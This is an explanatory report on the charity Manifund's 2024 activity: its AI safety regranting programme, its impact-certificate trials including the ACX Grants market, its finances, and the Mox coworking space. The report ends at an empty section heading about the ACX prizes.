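# Manifund in 2024: AI Safety Regranting, Impact Certificates and the EA Community Choice Round

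## What Manifund is and how it reported on 2024

Manifund is a small US charity that runs a public website for funding charitable projects. Most of the money goes to AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. People post proposals, donors and grantmakers discuss them in open comments, and Manifund pays out the money. Many of its users belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing good that achieve the most per dollar. Manifund's staff choose few of the projects themselves and are mainly interested in testing rules by which other people choose them.

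Manifund mainly funded projects in three ways in 2024. Under regranting, a donor's money goes to chosen individuals, called regrantors, who each decide alone which projects to recommend for funding. An impact certificate is a share in a charitable project, and it pays out if a funder later awards the project a prize for its results. Manifund's *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* launched a round in which members of the EA community directed $200,000 from an anonymous donor. The site also has a standing open call, where anyone can post a proposal and raise money, as on Kickstarter.

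### Origins and staff

Manifund began as a side project of Manifold, a prediction market company whose users bet play money, called mana, on future events. Manifold co-founder Austin Chen describes this history in *What happened to impact markets* (2026). The legal entity, Manifold for Charity Inc., existed to let traders turn their winnings into donations. Around April 2022, the FTX Future Fund approved $500,000 for the scheme. The fund was a large EA grantmaker that collapsed with the crypto exchange FTX later that year.

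The purpose changed when Scott Alexander, author of the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), looked for a new way to fund projects after the first round of his ACX Grants. Chen suspects that Alexander hated picking winners himself. They agreed on a small trial of impact certificates, limited to forecasting projects because Alexander felt able to judge those. Chen and Rachel Weinberg built the first version of the site in less than two weeks, and the trial started in January 2023.

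Manifund's founders then had six months with little to do, since nobody could award prizes until the projects had produced something. During that time Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had just come from the Future Fund, asked whether they would organise regranting of the kind the Fund had tried in 2022, and he put them in touch with a donor. The resulting programme moved most of Manifund's money in its first year.

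Chen worked for both Manifold and Manifund until early 2024. In its retrospective on the first quarter of that year, Manifund announced that he had left Manifold to work on the charity. By then the two organizations were separately incorporated, had separate finances and shared no employees. Chen was considering a new name for Manifund to make the split clearer, though it kept the old one. The same retrospective introduced Saul Munn, the charity's first full-time hire since it started, who took on strategy and operations. Until then, its only staff had been Weinberg, full time, and Chen, about half time. Two consultants also helped. Dave Kasten interviewed charity leaders outside EA about impact certificates, and Lily Jordan wrote explanations of how Manifund works and improved the site.

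The board was also small, with Chen, Barak Gila and Vishal Maini as its three members. Gila and Maini had joined when the charity's only work was passing on mana donations. Chen wanted to add people who knew the areas Manifund was expanding into.

### How money reaches a project

Donors on Manifund give to Manifund itself rather than to the project. This matters because Manifund has 501(c)(3) status, the US tax category that makes donations deductible, while many of the people it funds are lone researchers or groups too new to have it. It matters even more for donors with a donor-advised fund, an account from which the holder recommends gifts to charities. In an online comment about one such gift, Chen explained that these donors need a charity like Manifund as an intermediary until the recipient gets its own 501(c)(3) status.

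Donors send money by bank transfer, in crypto or from a donor-advised fund, and it appears as a balance on the site. The donor, or a regrantor to whom the donor has delegated the choice, commits some of it to a posted project. Manifund screens the project and can refuse it. The recipient signs a grant agreement, Manifund countersigns, and the recipient withdraws the money. Manifund therefore makes the final decision on regrantors' recommendations, although it rarely rejects one. At the end of 2023 it turned down two that it would normally have approved, because the regrantors had offered more money than was left.

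Manifund has also used its charitable status in more unusual ways. Its annual review of 2023 describes two loans of $300,000 each. One went to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the Lighthaven venue in Berkeley, and the other to AltX, the trading firm of Marcus Abramovitch, who was also a Manifund regrantor. The review reports a "nice return" on both. Manifund also put $40,000 into Lantern Bioworks, a company selling a bacterium meant to prevent cavities, as an early-stage investment instead of a donation.

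### The 2023 baseline

Manifund's 2023 review is the closest thing it has published to a full set of accounts, and it is the natural baseline for 2024. It reports that Manifund sent $2.06m to 88 projects, through 54 grants worth $2.012m and 34 impact certificates worth $45,000. Of this, $1.57m went to 27 technical AI safety projects. AI governance, biosecurity and general science each received around $100,000.

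The total came from very few sources. One anonymous donor, called "D" in the review, supplied a regranting pool of $1.4m, about two-thirds of everything Manifund moved. Donors and investors with no tie to the charity contributed $135,000, or less than 7%.

Chen and Weinberg scored their own programmes out of ten. They gave regranting an 8 for the small budgets and a 7 for the large ones, impact certificates a 7, the open call a 6 and the old mana donation scheme a 4. They gave their lowest score, a 2, to an attempt to attach certificates to an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, then the largest EA funder. Most of the essayists, including every eventual winner, declined to take part.

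Manifund listed among its strengths its website, faster payments than other EA funders made, and what it believed was the largest database of public EA grant applications. It also worked with other funders more than was usual. For instance, it built a dashboard where applicants to EA Funds, another grantmaker, could track their applications.

Manifund acknowledged that its regranting model makes grant quality hard for it to judge. It gives regrantors budgets because they know their fields better than it does, so it is badly placed to tell whether they chose well. The review's verdict that quality was "pretty high" rests largely on trusting the regrantors' own judgment.

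The list of weaknesses is longer and starts with funding. Manifund had pitched Open Philanthropy, the Lightspeed grants programme and the startup accelerator Y Combinator without success, and had not seriously tried to find donors outside EA. Unlike Manifold, it had no community of people who visited the site for fun. Grantmakers and recipients had little contact after the grant, and every programme took a lot of staff time to set up. Chen also wondered whether 1.5 people were trying to do too many things.

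Later figures for 2023 do not match the review. Manifund wrote in its newsletter of 28 October 2024, *5 homegrown EA projects, seeking small donors*, that it had filed its Form 990, the yearly return that US charities make to the tax authorities, and that in 2023 it had raised about $3m and paid out about $2.6m. The review reported $2.22m deposited and $2.06m sent to projects. Manifund has not explained the gap. A likely reason is that the tax return covers the whole legal entity, including salaries, running costs and the mana donations, while the review counts what passed through the site to projects, so $2.06m is the safer figure for grantmaking. The two loans come to $600,000, close to the difference in money paid out, but a loan does not normally count as spending on this form.

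### The record for 2024

Manifund seems never to have written a review of 2024 to match the one for 2023. Its newsletter carries nothing between an invitation to a party on 9 December 2024 and a report on a hackathon in March 2025, and searches elsewhere turn up no such review. What exists is a trail of documents, each written for some other purpose:

- an application for funding from early 2024, with totals to date and goals for the year
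- the first-quarter retrospective, from the spring
- the announcement of EA Community Choice
- the newsletter of 28 October, which promised a write-up of that round "someday"
- the December invitation
- an appeal for donations of 31 March 2025, with a summary of Manifund's track record
- Jesse Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, from the spring of 2025, which looks back at regrants made in 2023 and 2024
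- two texts of 2026, Chen's essay on impact markets and Manifund's *One year of Mox, and fundraising for year 2* (2026)

Staff wrote all of these, and several ask for money. Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund when he wrote his review, calls it "low-confidence hot takes" and also uses it to invite donors to fund the next round. The first-quarter retrospective is the most useful, because Manifund reports disappointments in it at length and had little to gain by doing so.

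None of these documents gives a total for the calendar year, but they allow a rough estimate. In the early application, Manifund reported a total of about $3.3m across 128 projects so far. That is $1.2m and 40 projects more than in the review, and most of the increase probably came from that winter's ACX Grants, in which Alexander directed $1.35m to 33 projects and Manifund handled the payments. By the end of March 2025 the total had passed $5m. Subtracting 2023 leaves roughly $2.4m to $3m for the following fifteen months, depending on which of the two 2023 figures is used. The announced programme sizes add up to a similar sum, with $1.35m in direct ACX grants, about $1.6m in regrantors' budgets and $200,000 for the community round.

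Manifund may therefore have moved somewhat more money in 2024 than in 2023. In the same application, it had set a goal of moving between $10m and $100m in 2024.

### The course of the year

Manifund spent the first quarter winding up three rounds of impact certificates, of which the ACX one was by far the largest, and was left "less excited by impact certs than before". It said it was still looking for product-market fit, a startup term for having something that enough people want. Its plans for the second quarter included renewing regranting and running a contest, with $45,000 in prizes offered by the investor Nat Friedman and others, for understanding Mixtral, an openly available language model. It was also talking to the magazine Asterisk, the campaign group PauseAI and the forecasting organisation Sage about fiscal sponsorship, in which it would lend them its charitable status.

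Manifund spent much of the year on events. Manifest, a festival for forecasting and prediction markets, ran from 7 to 9 June. It was a Manifold event in spirit, but Weinberg and Munn led the planning from Manifund's side. In the autumn, Chen and Weinberg were paying out the EA Community Choice grants and organising The Curve, a conference meant to bring AI safety people together with the San Francisco tech scene. The October newsletter describes "a quiet couple of months", during which the two also took time off to look after a newborn.

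According to the same newsletter, Manifund was still waiting for an answer to a funding request it had made to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The request mattered because an earlier grant from that fund had paid for most of the small regrantors' budgets in 2023, and Manifund had found few other backers for its own costs. It is unclear how the fund answered. By 2025, Manifund was asking large donors to its regranting program to add 5% for its operating budget.

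On 14 December the charity held a one-day gathering for its users at Lighthaven. In *minifest*, Chen (2024) billed it as a "cozy" festival. The invitation also mentioned talks about a 100-person office and coworking space in San Francisco, which traders on Manifold gave a 70% chance. Chen gave his reasons for the space in a talk at the event. According to his notes, *Thoughts on running an office & community space in San Francisco*, the AI labs and startups are in the city, people dislike crossing the bridge to Berkeley, and the local EA scene was "surprisingly weak" compared with London's or New York's.

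The space opened on 15 February 2025 under the name Mox, with $300,000 of Manifund's money to cover the deposit, rent and first costs. When it appealed for funds in March 2025, Mox had about two months of runway and no outside funding. The page for that appeal, Manifund's *Mox, a coworking & events space in SF*, shows $251,519 raised towards a goal of $400,000. A year after opening, Mox reported 183 active members, 377 events and 15 private offices. It was spending about $1.2m a year, less than the lowest budget it had first proposed, $1.6m. It had earned around $600,000 from members and clients, and Manifund had contributed $500,000 in grants, more than all the other grant funders Mox listed. The membership and event figures measure activity, and apart from testimonials Mox offered little evidence of what its members achieved because of the space. But the side project now cost nearly as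 much to run each year as the 2024 regrantors had been given to distribute, which shows how far Manifund's attention had shifted.

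## AI safety regranting: experts with their own budgets

Regranting was still Manifund's largest AI safety programme in 2024. The rationale is that people who work in a field hear about promising projects before a foundation does, and that one person can decide faster than a committee. The FTX Future Fund had distributed about $100m in six months through its regranting scheme. Manifund copied the scheme in 2023 with about $2m.

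### One regrant, step by step

A conference trip in the spring of 2024 is a small example of the process. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, had just received a budget of $225,000 and wanted to help Joar Skalse, a researcher he had once supervised, present a paper in Vienna. Gleave asked Skalse for an estimate of the travel costs, checked that it looked reasonable and added something for food.

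Gleave then posted his reasons on the site, in a form that asks for the points in favour, the regrantor's reservations, how they chose the amount and any conflicts of interest. He thought the grant was a very cheap way to spread a good paper. He also wrote that the paper was very theoretical and might never make AI safer in practice, and that Skalse was doing contract work for FAR.AI at the time. The $1,500 payment appears on Gleave's account page, Manifund's *Adam Gleave*.

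Before paying a grant, Manifund checks that it is legal, genuine and within Manifund's charitable mission. It publishes every grant with the names, the amount and the rationale, and refers people with confidential projects to other funders. Its rules on self-dealing have become stricter. An older version allowed regrantors to fund their own projects, subject to extra scrutiny. By about early 2025, they could do so only "in certain circumstances" and generally could not pay their own salaries.

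Manifund says it can get money for an urgent grant into the recipient's bank account less than a week after the recommendation. This doesn't include the time a regrantor takes to find and decide on a project, which is often longer. The extra 5% from large donors goes towards Manifund's costs. The regrantors of 2023 were volunteers, although the Future Fund had paid its regrantors.

### Who the 2024 regrantors were

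Manifund does not seem to have kept a public list of the 2024 regrantors and their budgets, but their account pages show deposits and payments. The pages *Neel Nanda* and *Ryan Kidd* show that the two men received $250,000 each. Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Kidd co-founded MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. With Gleave's $225,000, the total for the three is $725,000.

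At least three others probably belong to the same round. Joel Becker, who evaluates AI systems, has been a regrantor every year, according to Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors*. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), made grants of $200,000 and $250,000 that Manifund reviewed in the spring of 2025, before the next round. If both drew on 2024 budgets, the total is at least $1.175m. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was probably a seventh regrantor.

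This fits the figure of about $1.6m for the whole round, as does Manifund's dashboard, *Where regrantors give*. The dashboard shows $5.1m in regrants since 2023, of which $2.0m belongs to the cycle that began in April 2025, so regrantors gave away about $3.1m in 185 grants during the first two rounds. Subtracting the $1.5m that Manifund announced from its main donor in 2023 leaves $1.6m for the second round, or somewhat less after subtracting the smaller 2023 budgets as well.

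Other sites give totals of $1.5m to $2m for 2024 and count 12 or 13 regrantors. At least one seems to have confused 2024 with 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Funding Program* lists 13 budgets for 2024, the largest $350,000, and puts the sum at $1.575m, although the amounts add up to $1.75m. Manifund reports 13 regrantors for 2025, and Nanda received exactly $350,000 that year, in two deposits. The list includes none of the three documented budgets for 2024.

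### What they funded

The largest grant with a firm date in 2024 was the $190,000 that Hendrycks gave in January, probably from his 2023 budget. A PhD student and an undergraduate used it to pay consultants for about 3,600 questions about dangerous knowledge, such as how to make weapons or attack computer systems. These questions became the WMDP benchmark, which researchers use to test "unlearning", the attempt to remove such knowledge from a trained model. Manifund calls WMDP the standard benchmark in that subfield.

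Nanda funded work close to his own specialty. He gave $55,000 for four to six months of independent work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. He also paid $16,047 for computing time so that four MATS scholars could scale up a new method before a conference deadline, which a foundation that takes months to decide would have missed.

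Gleave explained his grants in the most detail, including his doubts. Around August he gave $10,000 so that two researchers could move to Montreal early and work in person with others on a new research agenda. He was sceptical of the agenda, but enough people were excited about it that he thought it worth exploring. He gave $38,952 to Alex Lintz, who had started an organisation expecting funding that then fell through. Gleave wrote that he would not normally pay for such work after the fact.

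Kidd spread his money most widely, making 23 payments by early 2025. The largest was $39,000 for an AI safety textbook. Smaller ones included $820 for a conference trip and $500 for graduate school application fees.

### The *Shallow review* of AI safety

Manifund often cites one 2024 grant when it argues for regranting. In 2023, Gavin Leech, a founder of the research consultancy Arb, co-wrote a guide to AI safety research that listed the main lines of work, along with the resources behind each one and criticisms of it. In autumn 2024 he asked for at least $8,000 to update the guide, or about $17,000 for a fuller version. Nanda gave $8,000 because he thought such a list was useful to newcomers and Leech had convinced him that enough people read the old one.

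Nanda's money arrived while Chen was writing the October newsletter, which recommended the project to small donors. Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy replied that his organisation had learned of the project from Chen's post and planned to recommend $5,000. Kidd added $1,000 and other donors added $12,000, so Leech received more than he had asked for and kept the surplus for a 2025 edition.

Funders rarely confirm in public where they heard of a project, so the publicity clearly worked. But Putz also pointed out that Leech could have applied to an existing Open Philanthropy programme, and guessed that a decision would have taken much less than three months. Chen had assumed that the programme was for larger projects. Manifund therefore brought the two sides together sooner, but the update might have been funded anyway. Manifund later overstated the effect of Chen's post, writing in 2026 that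 it led Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy now calls itself, "to fund the rest", when other donors gave more than twice as much as Coefficient Giving did.

Leech published the update in December 2024. It received about half as many upvotes on the forum LessWrong as the first edition, and a planned report for policymakers never appeared because Open Philanthropy declined to fund it. Richardson would have endorsed the grant even knowing this, according to *What makes a good "regrant"?*. Nanda was less sure that the grant had been particularly good.

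### Good regrants and poor fits

The *Shallow review* is one of three grants Richardson names as favourites. Another went to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology that two people ran part-time on $35,000 a year. Becker and Hubinger gave it $37,000 across 2023 and 2024. Becker argued that it was short of money because philanthropists lack expertise on China and fear the politics, and advertisers can be nervous for similar reasons. Its Substack audience has since grown from 26,000 to 51,000, and it was covering the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before the market panic of January 2025.

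Timaeus, the best known of the three, received its grant before 2024. In August 2023, four regrantors gave $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland and colleagues to explore developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland at MATS, gave the most. The grant was meant only to find out whether the idea was worth pursuing, and Richardson thinks it was. Hoogland says the money let the team start months earlier and the public endorsements helped with later funders. Richardson thinks those funders would probably have supported the team anyway, so the safest estimate is that the grant gave it a few months' head start.

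Gleave gave Timaeus a $50,000 regrant in about August 2024. By then it was operating and had produced research. Gleave was impressed by the team but wrote that he had not had time to evaluate its research in depth and did not want others to defer to him.

Richardson also names three grants that suited regranting poorly:

- **Epoch AI**, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, got $200,000 from Aschenbrenner to pilot a benchmark. The proposal kept most details confidential, and Epoch already had large funders. Richardson also worries that benchmarks speed up AI development, because companies can train models on them. He cites FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned from Epoch. Kidd took the opposite view in a comment on Manifund, suggesting that a grant would make Epoch less dependent on OpenAI.
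- **CAIS** got $250,000 from its own director, Hendrycks, for a site of AI safety essays now called AI Frontiers. Richardson likes the site. But a donor who values Hendrycks's work at CAIS can give to CAIS directly, and regranting exists for donors who want his judgment of other people's work. Hendrycks objected that the site was only weeks old and that WMDP, a similar grant, would be a fairer test.
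- **SaferAI**, a French organisation that works on AI risk management, got $100,000 from Gleave in February 2025. Richardson fears that it is growing faster than its fairly inexperienced leaders can handle, a concern Gleave shares. Gleave still supports the grant, since few groups of this kind have any influence in the EU and SaferAI cannot take Open Philanthropy's money.

In a comment within the review, Chen says that none of these grants was bad in itself. He compares them to topping up a company that has already raised serious money, whereas Manifund wants regrantors to act like the first investors. The three poor fits received $550,000 in total, and the three favourites $189,200. If all the poor fits came out of 2024 budgets, as seems likely, about a third of that year's money went to grants that Manifund does not consider good uses of regranting.

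### Where the case for regranting is weak

Manifund argues that a regrantor who decides alone will take more risks than a committee and feel more responsible for the result. Gleave's Montreal grant gives this some support. Even Gleave doubted the research, so a committee might well have voted it down. But separate budgets can also delay grants. Chen recalls a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Everyone thought both were obviously good, but each hoped someone else would pay.

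Time is the more serious constraint. Manifund wants regrantors to spend at least five hours a month on the work, on top of demanding jobs. Chen listed slow spending among his top concerns as early as 2023, and the account pages support his concern. Gleave used $35,530 of his first budget of $400,000 and returned the rest. Nanda had spent about $117,000 of his $250,000 when the next budget arrived in 2025. Slow spending is at odds with the programme's main selling point, which is speed, although saving money for better projects can be sensible. Chen also admits that famous, busy regrantors make it easier for Manifund to raise money, which gives it a reason to choose them even if they have little time.

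Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid under this model. Manifund encourages "local" grants to people whom a regrantor knows and a foundation does not, often former students, colleagues or tenants. When Gleave funded Timaeus, he was informally advising it, and its founder worked from FAR.AI's coworking space. Kidd has disclosed similar ties to Australian groups. The same problem arose with Manifund's own staff in 2023, when a commenter objected to a $50,000 budget for Weinberg, who is married to Chen. Chen answered that the two of them held budgets so that they would have to use their own product. Public disclosure lets outsiders judge such cases, which few grantmakers allow. But the regrantor still makes the decision alone, and Manifund mostly checks whether the grant is eligible.

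Manifund also describes regranting as proactive, in contrast to funders that wait for applications. The best example is again from 2023, when Becker learned that Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness, was hesitating to ask AI companies for a desk and access to their models. He paid Long $7,200 for five weeks of research, so that Long did not have to spend that time applying for jobs. But many other regrants, including the one for the *Shallow review*, began with a proposal on the site, and in 2026 Manifund was still saying that it planned to search more actively.

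### The 2025 and 2026 programmes

Manifund raised $2.25m for 2025 and announced an initial ten regrantors. Nanda and Becker returned, and Leech and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo joined. Apollo had received regrants in 2023. Manifund now told regrantors that it preferred grants that were "local, small & fast" and was less keen on organisations that had already raised $1m. It mostly avoided inviting professional grantmakers, since they have other ways to get projects funded, but made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview Philanthropy, which rarely considers grants under $200,000.

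Regrantors still made large grants to well-known organisations after the new guidance. The dashboard lists 146 grants in this cycle, which ran until June 2026. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors, including $200,000 from Nanda. Lightcone Infrastructure received $135,000 from four. Together, the two organisations received a quarter of the money. Hobbhahn had meant to fund research on scheming AI, but he gave Lightcone about half of his remaining budget. He added on his Manifund page that institutions ought to fund Lightcone instead. Other regrantors replied, in effect, that the usual institutions would not. If they are right, a regrant to a well-known organisation can still be a good use of money, and the organisation's size is a poor guide to how much difference the grant makes.

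For 2026, Manifund is appealing for at least $2m, which would give 10 to 15 people a starting budget of $100,000 each. With $5m, it would give $200,000 to each of 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 to each of 20 others. It supports the appeal with six early successes:

| Project | Date of regrants | Amount | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom | July 2023 | $27,500 | Widely used tools for studying the inside of AI models |
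| Timaeus | August 2023 | $143,000 | Joined Resolution, which received a $160m grant |
| Apollo Research | August–December 2023 | $335,000 | Grew to about forty people and tests models for AI companies |
| ChinaTalk | September 2023–August 2024 | $38,000 | Five full-time staff |
| Rob Long | October 2023 | $7,200 | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2m |
| WMDP | January 2024 | $190,000 | Standard benchmark for unlearning |

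Only WMDP dates wholly from 2024, so the list is mostly evidence about the 2023 round. It also covers only six of 331 grants. Manifund had Anthropic's Claude rank its past regrants, then chose mainly from the top of that ranking, and it gave no matching account of the grants that achieved nothing. Apollo had already raised $2m from larger funders when the regrantors funded it, and Manifund finds that case less exciting.

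The boldest claim is about Timaeus. *When you donate can matter more than where* treats donations as if they bought shares in a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. In 2026 Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant, $160m, to Resolution, which people from Timaeus and the UK's AI Security Institute founded. Manifund credits 20% of that grant to Timaeus. That share is $32m, about 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023, so the original $143,000 would now be "worth" $7.6m. Manifund has spent $5.2m on regranting in total.

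The 20% is a guess, though Manifund presents it as a cautious one. More seriously, the calculation measures a later funder's spending rather than the good the research did. It also credits the early donors with a full share of the growth, although Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found other money. The calculation does show that regrantors spotted a team early that the field's largest funder later valued very highly. That is good evidence of their judgement, at least in this case, but much weaker evidence that the programme was worth its cost.

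Manifund is also inviting people with at least $50,000 of their own to give to become self-funded regrantors in 2026. It hopes in particular to attract employees of AI companies, who know the field well and now have money to donate. Regrantors choose the projects and Manifund handles the paperwork, so they can fund individuals and companies as well as registered charities. They can also invest or lend. For example, Jueyan Zhang of the AI safety fund AISTOF arranged a $400,000 loan to the research lab Ink & Switch. Manifund's general policy is to return repayments to the regrantor's account for new grants. Because self-funded regrantors give their own money, Manifund can add more of them without first finding donors who trust them with a budget.

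## Impact certificates: selling shares in charitable projects

A regrantor who backs a poor project loses no money, and Manifund has few ways to tell good regrantors from lucky ones. Impact certificates are meant to solve both problems, because investors who choose well end up with more money to give away and those who choose badly end up with less. Manifund wound up three rounds in early 2024, but the prizes for the largest were still to come.

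### How a certificate pays out

In *Impact Markets*, Alexander compares certificates to venture capital for charity. Manifund calls the foundation that later awards the prize a retroactive funder, because it pays for results already achieved. In *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*, Alexander says the attraction is that an investor may believe in a plan that a grantmaker dismisses as impossible. The investor can pay for the plan and collect from the grantmaker if it works.

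Suppose a researcher wants to build a public database of AI accidents and values the project at $50,000. An investor pays $10,000 for 20% of it. A year later, a foundation awards the database a prize of $80,000. The investor receives 20% of that, or $16,000, in charitable dollars, which she can give to any charity but cannot withdraw for herself. The researcher kept the other 80% and receives $64,000. If no foundation awards a prize, the investor gets nothing back and has in effect donated $10,000.

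To break even, the investor needs 20% of the expected prize to be at least $10,000, so the expected prize must be at least $50,000. This threshold equals the valuation she bought at, and would be the same for a stake of any size at that valuation. The expected prize is the average of the possible prizes, weighted by their probabilities. If the prize is either $80,000 or nothing, the chance of success must be at least 62.5%.

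Deciding how much to pay for a successful project is harder. Alexander proposed that retroactive funders divide the grant they would have made in advance by the project's chance of success. A fund that would have given $20,000 to a conference with a 50% chance of success would pay $40,000 for the certificate if the conference succeeded. Over many projects, the fund would spend about as much as it would have on advance grants, but only on projects that succeeded.

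Commenters on Manifund's launch announcement for the 2024 ACX round doubted that funders could apply this rule. One asked what a funder should pay if an investor backs a project that costs $10 and has a 1% chance of producing $100 of value, and the project succeeds. Its expected value was only $1, so nobody would have given it a grant in advance, and there is no grant to scale up. A defender of the market answered $100, since the funder pays nothing for the 99 similar projects that fail. But a funder that always pays full value gets no surplus. With an ordinary grant, it might pay $1 for a project worth $10 and gain $9 of value, whereas here the $9 goes to investors and founders.

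Another commenter replied that ACX Grants had already passed up the chance to fund these projects cheaply. That answers much of the objection for this round, at least for ACX. The critic also worried about the investors, because the defender had said that each funder might handle such cases differently. A third commenter, who had discussed the design with Alexander at length, thought the funders would be fine but that a badly designed trial would teach little, because if it failed, nobody would know whether to blame impact markets in general or this version of one.

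### The ACX Grants market

Alexander and his evaluators first chose the projects they wanted to fund directly. Alexander's grants ranged from $1,000 for biology tutorial videos to $100,000 for projects such as a university campus in Zanzibar. He tried to avoid AI alignment but funded two such projects. He gave $59,000 to one of them, Apart Research, which supports new researchers in the field. Most applicants he turned down could then offer shares on Manifund.

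Alexander had warned that AI safety and EA community projects were more likely to end up on the market, since he found them hard to judge and had possible conflicts of interest. His posts, excerpted on the archive page *Manifund*, also mention a risk specific to certificates, which can skew incentives for projects that might do serious harm, presumably because investors can lose no more than what they invested, however much harm the project does. Manifund therefore planned to screen projects before listing them.

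About 140 applicants qualified for the market and expressed interest. Only 44 had signed the documents when it opened, and the number later rose to 53. The results, from Manifund's first-quarter retrospective, were far smaller than those of the direct grants:

| | Direct grants | Impact market |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 33 | 12 |
| Total | $1.35m | about $50,000 |
| Average per project | about $41,000 | about $4,200 |

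The 12 projects were those that reached their minimum funding bar, the amount a project must raise before it receives any money. One was a public online Turing test, in which people try to tell an AI from a human. Its creator, Cameron Jones, had to shut down an earlier version because it became so popular that it was too expensive to run. Another was Legal Impact for Chickens, which brings lawsuits over the treatment of farmed animals.

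The 12 projects had a combined valuation of about $200,000, so investors bought roughly a quarter of the shares. If they held similar shares in each project, they would need total prizes of about $200,000 to get their money back, and the founders would keep $150,000 of that. Prizes would have to average nearly $17,000 per project, which is modest compared with the average direct grant. If half the projects won nothing, the others would need about $33,000 each.

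Five prospective funders were to supply these prizes: the next round of ACX Grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and three funds run by EA Funds (the Long-Term Future Fund, the Animal Welfare Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund). Manifund noted that together they gave away roughly $5m to $33m a year. That figure covers all their giving, and Manifund did not say how much, if anything, any of them had reserved for prizes. According to the round's page, Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024*, funders had only "expressed interest".

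The list was also narrow. Manifold Markets' *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* had asked particularly for funders outside the usual EA areas, in fields such as biology and social science, but apart from ACX itself, none of the five was of this kind. Lily Jordan, Manifund's consultant, recommended a proposed journal of psychiatry and psychology but did not expect the Survival and Flourishing Fund or the Long-Term Future Fund to pay for it. Alexander was probably the only realistic buyer for projects like that.

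Investors had other reasons to stay away. US securities rules limited the first trial, in 2023, to people with high incomes or more than $1m in wealth. Manifund opened the 2024 market to everyone by paying out in charitable dollars, which Alexander admitted was "less fun". This meant nobody could make a personal profit, so the market had little to offer people who were not already donors.

Manifund thought the auction was too complicated and the criteria for prizes too vague. The projects had no common theme, which made them hard to compare, and Alexander had already chosen the obviously good ones. The project that attracted the most attention that spring was one he had chosen, a drone that finds mosquitoes by sonar and kills them with its propellers. A video of the sonar got a million views, and ten people donated more than $2,500 in total without using certificates.

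Manifund advertises payment within a week, but several unrelated problems with Mercury, its payment processor, delayed a few grants by about four to five weeks. The vast majority of grants went through normally.

### Lending investors the money

Halfway through the round, the market was getting less attention than Manifund had hoped, so Manifund gave "micro-regrantors" $500 each to invest in ACX certificates. They could donate any profit to a charity of their choice. Manifund received 26 applications within days and accepted 24.

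Anton Makiievskyi, one of the donors behind the direct grants, paid for all the budgets. He later gave an extra $5,000 to one participant, Jason, whose comments on the proposals had impressed him. He provided $17,000 in total, about a third of what the market raised, so a good part of the apparent demand for certificates was his money.

Manifund called the scheme "a huge success". The participants left thoughtful comments, helped it find problems with the site and drew in at least one large donor. The 17 who filled in a feedback form rated the experience 3.8 out of 5 on average. One had joined to find out whether grantmaking was "wizardry for the talented few" or something ordinary EA members could do, and decided it was somewhere in between.

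The scheme did less to support the case for certificates. Most projects needed more than $500, so participants had to agree on where to put their money, but few used the chat channel set up for this. Some found the valuations and auctions extremely confusing, and others strongly disliked being asked to seek a profit. Participants mostly seem to have enjoyed choosing and discussing projects, which they could have done just as well with ordinary donations.

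### The Manifold Community Fund and the ChinaTalk contest

The Manifold Community Fund ran from November 2023 to February 2024 and paid $16,000 to 12 projects for users of the prediction market site. Manifund also used it to test changes before the ACX round, and dropped most of them.

The judges offered to buy certificates every month instead of only at the end. Their comments helped the founders, but the offers covered only the work done so far. Anyone who expected a project to improve was better off waiting, so nobody accepted an offer until the final round. Judging also took longer than expected and was not much fun. Fewer of Manifold's staff took part each month, and the last evaluations came a month late.

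Manifund also added an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price at which it will buy or sell. In earlier rounds, hardly anyone had traded after the first sale because sellers had to find buyers. Trading picked up, but prices were too high. People who thought a project was overvalued could sell shares they owned, but those who owned none couldn't bet against it. The market maker also needed cash and shares to start with, which pushed up initial valuations.

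The third change was to drop the auction. Founders now named one amount that was both their minimum and their goal. They risked getting nothing if they asked for too much, or less than investors might have offered if they asked for too little. Manifund had hoped this would be simpler, but people were more confused than before.

Manifund was happy with some of the work, including improvements to Manifold's code and updates to Calibration City, a site that measures how accurate prediction markets are. But the best projects had received no money from investors in advance, which supports Manifund's conclusion that a simple prize would have worked just as well.

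The ChinaTalk contest offered $6,000 for essays that made a bold prediction about China's future. Manifund had failed once before to attach certificates to an essay contest, partly because it had no official partnership with the organiser. This time it partnered officially with ChinaTalk, which did most of the promotion and organising for a fee.

A writer could sell part of a possible prize in advance. Alexander had given an example based on the earlier contest's first prize of $50,000. A writer who thinks she has a 10% chance of winning it values her essay at $5,000. An investor who puts the chance at 20% values it at $10,000, so both expect to gain if they trade at $7,500. But the ChinaTalk contest attracted no investors, and Manifund's site lists only nine entries. Contestants found the certificates confusing and had technical trouble submitting their essays. Few of the essays made the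 kind of concrete prediction Manifund wanted. Lily Ottinger won with an essay on a second Sino-Soviet split.

Manifund admitted that the contest had been about its third priority. More attention from Manifund might have brought in more essays, but probably not investors. Writing an essay takes time but very little money, so investors have little to fund.

After all three trials, Manifund reported that investors had been hard to find and that it knew of no case in which certificates had led to better funding decisions. This was a fair assessment of the two smaller rounds, but it was too early to judge the ACX market. The test there was whether investors had found good projects that Alexander had missed, and this depended on the prizes.

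### What happened to the ACX prizes

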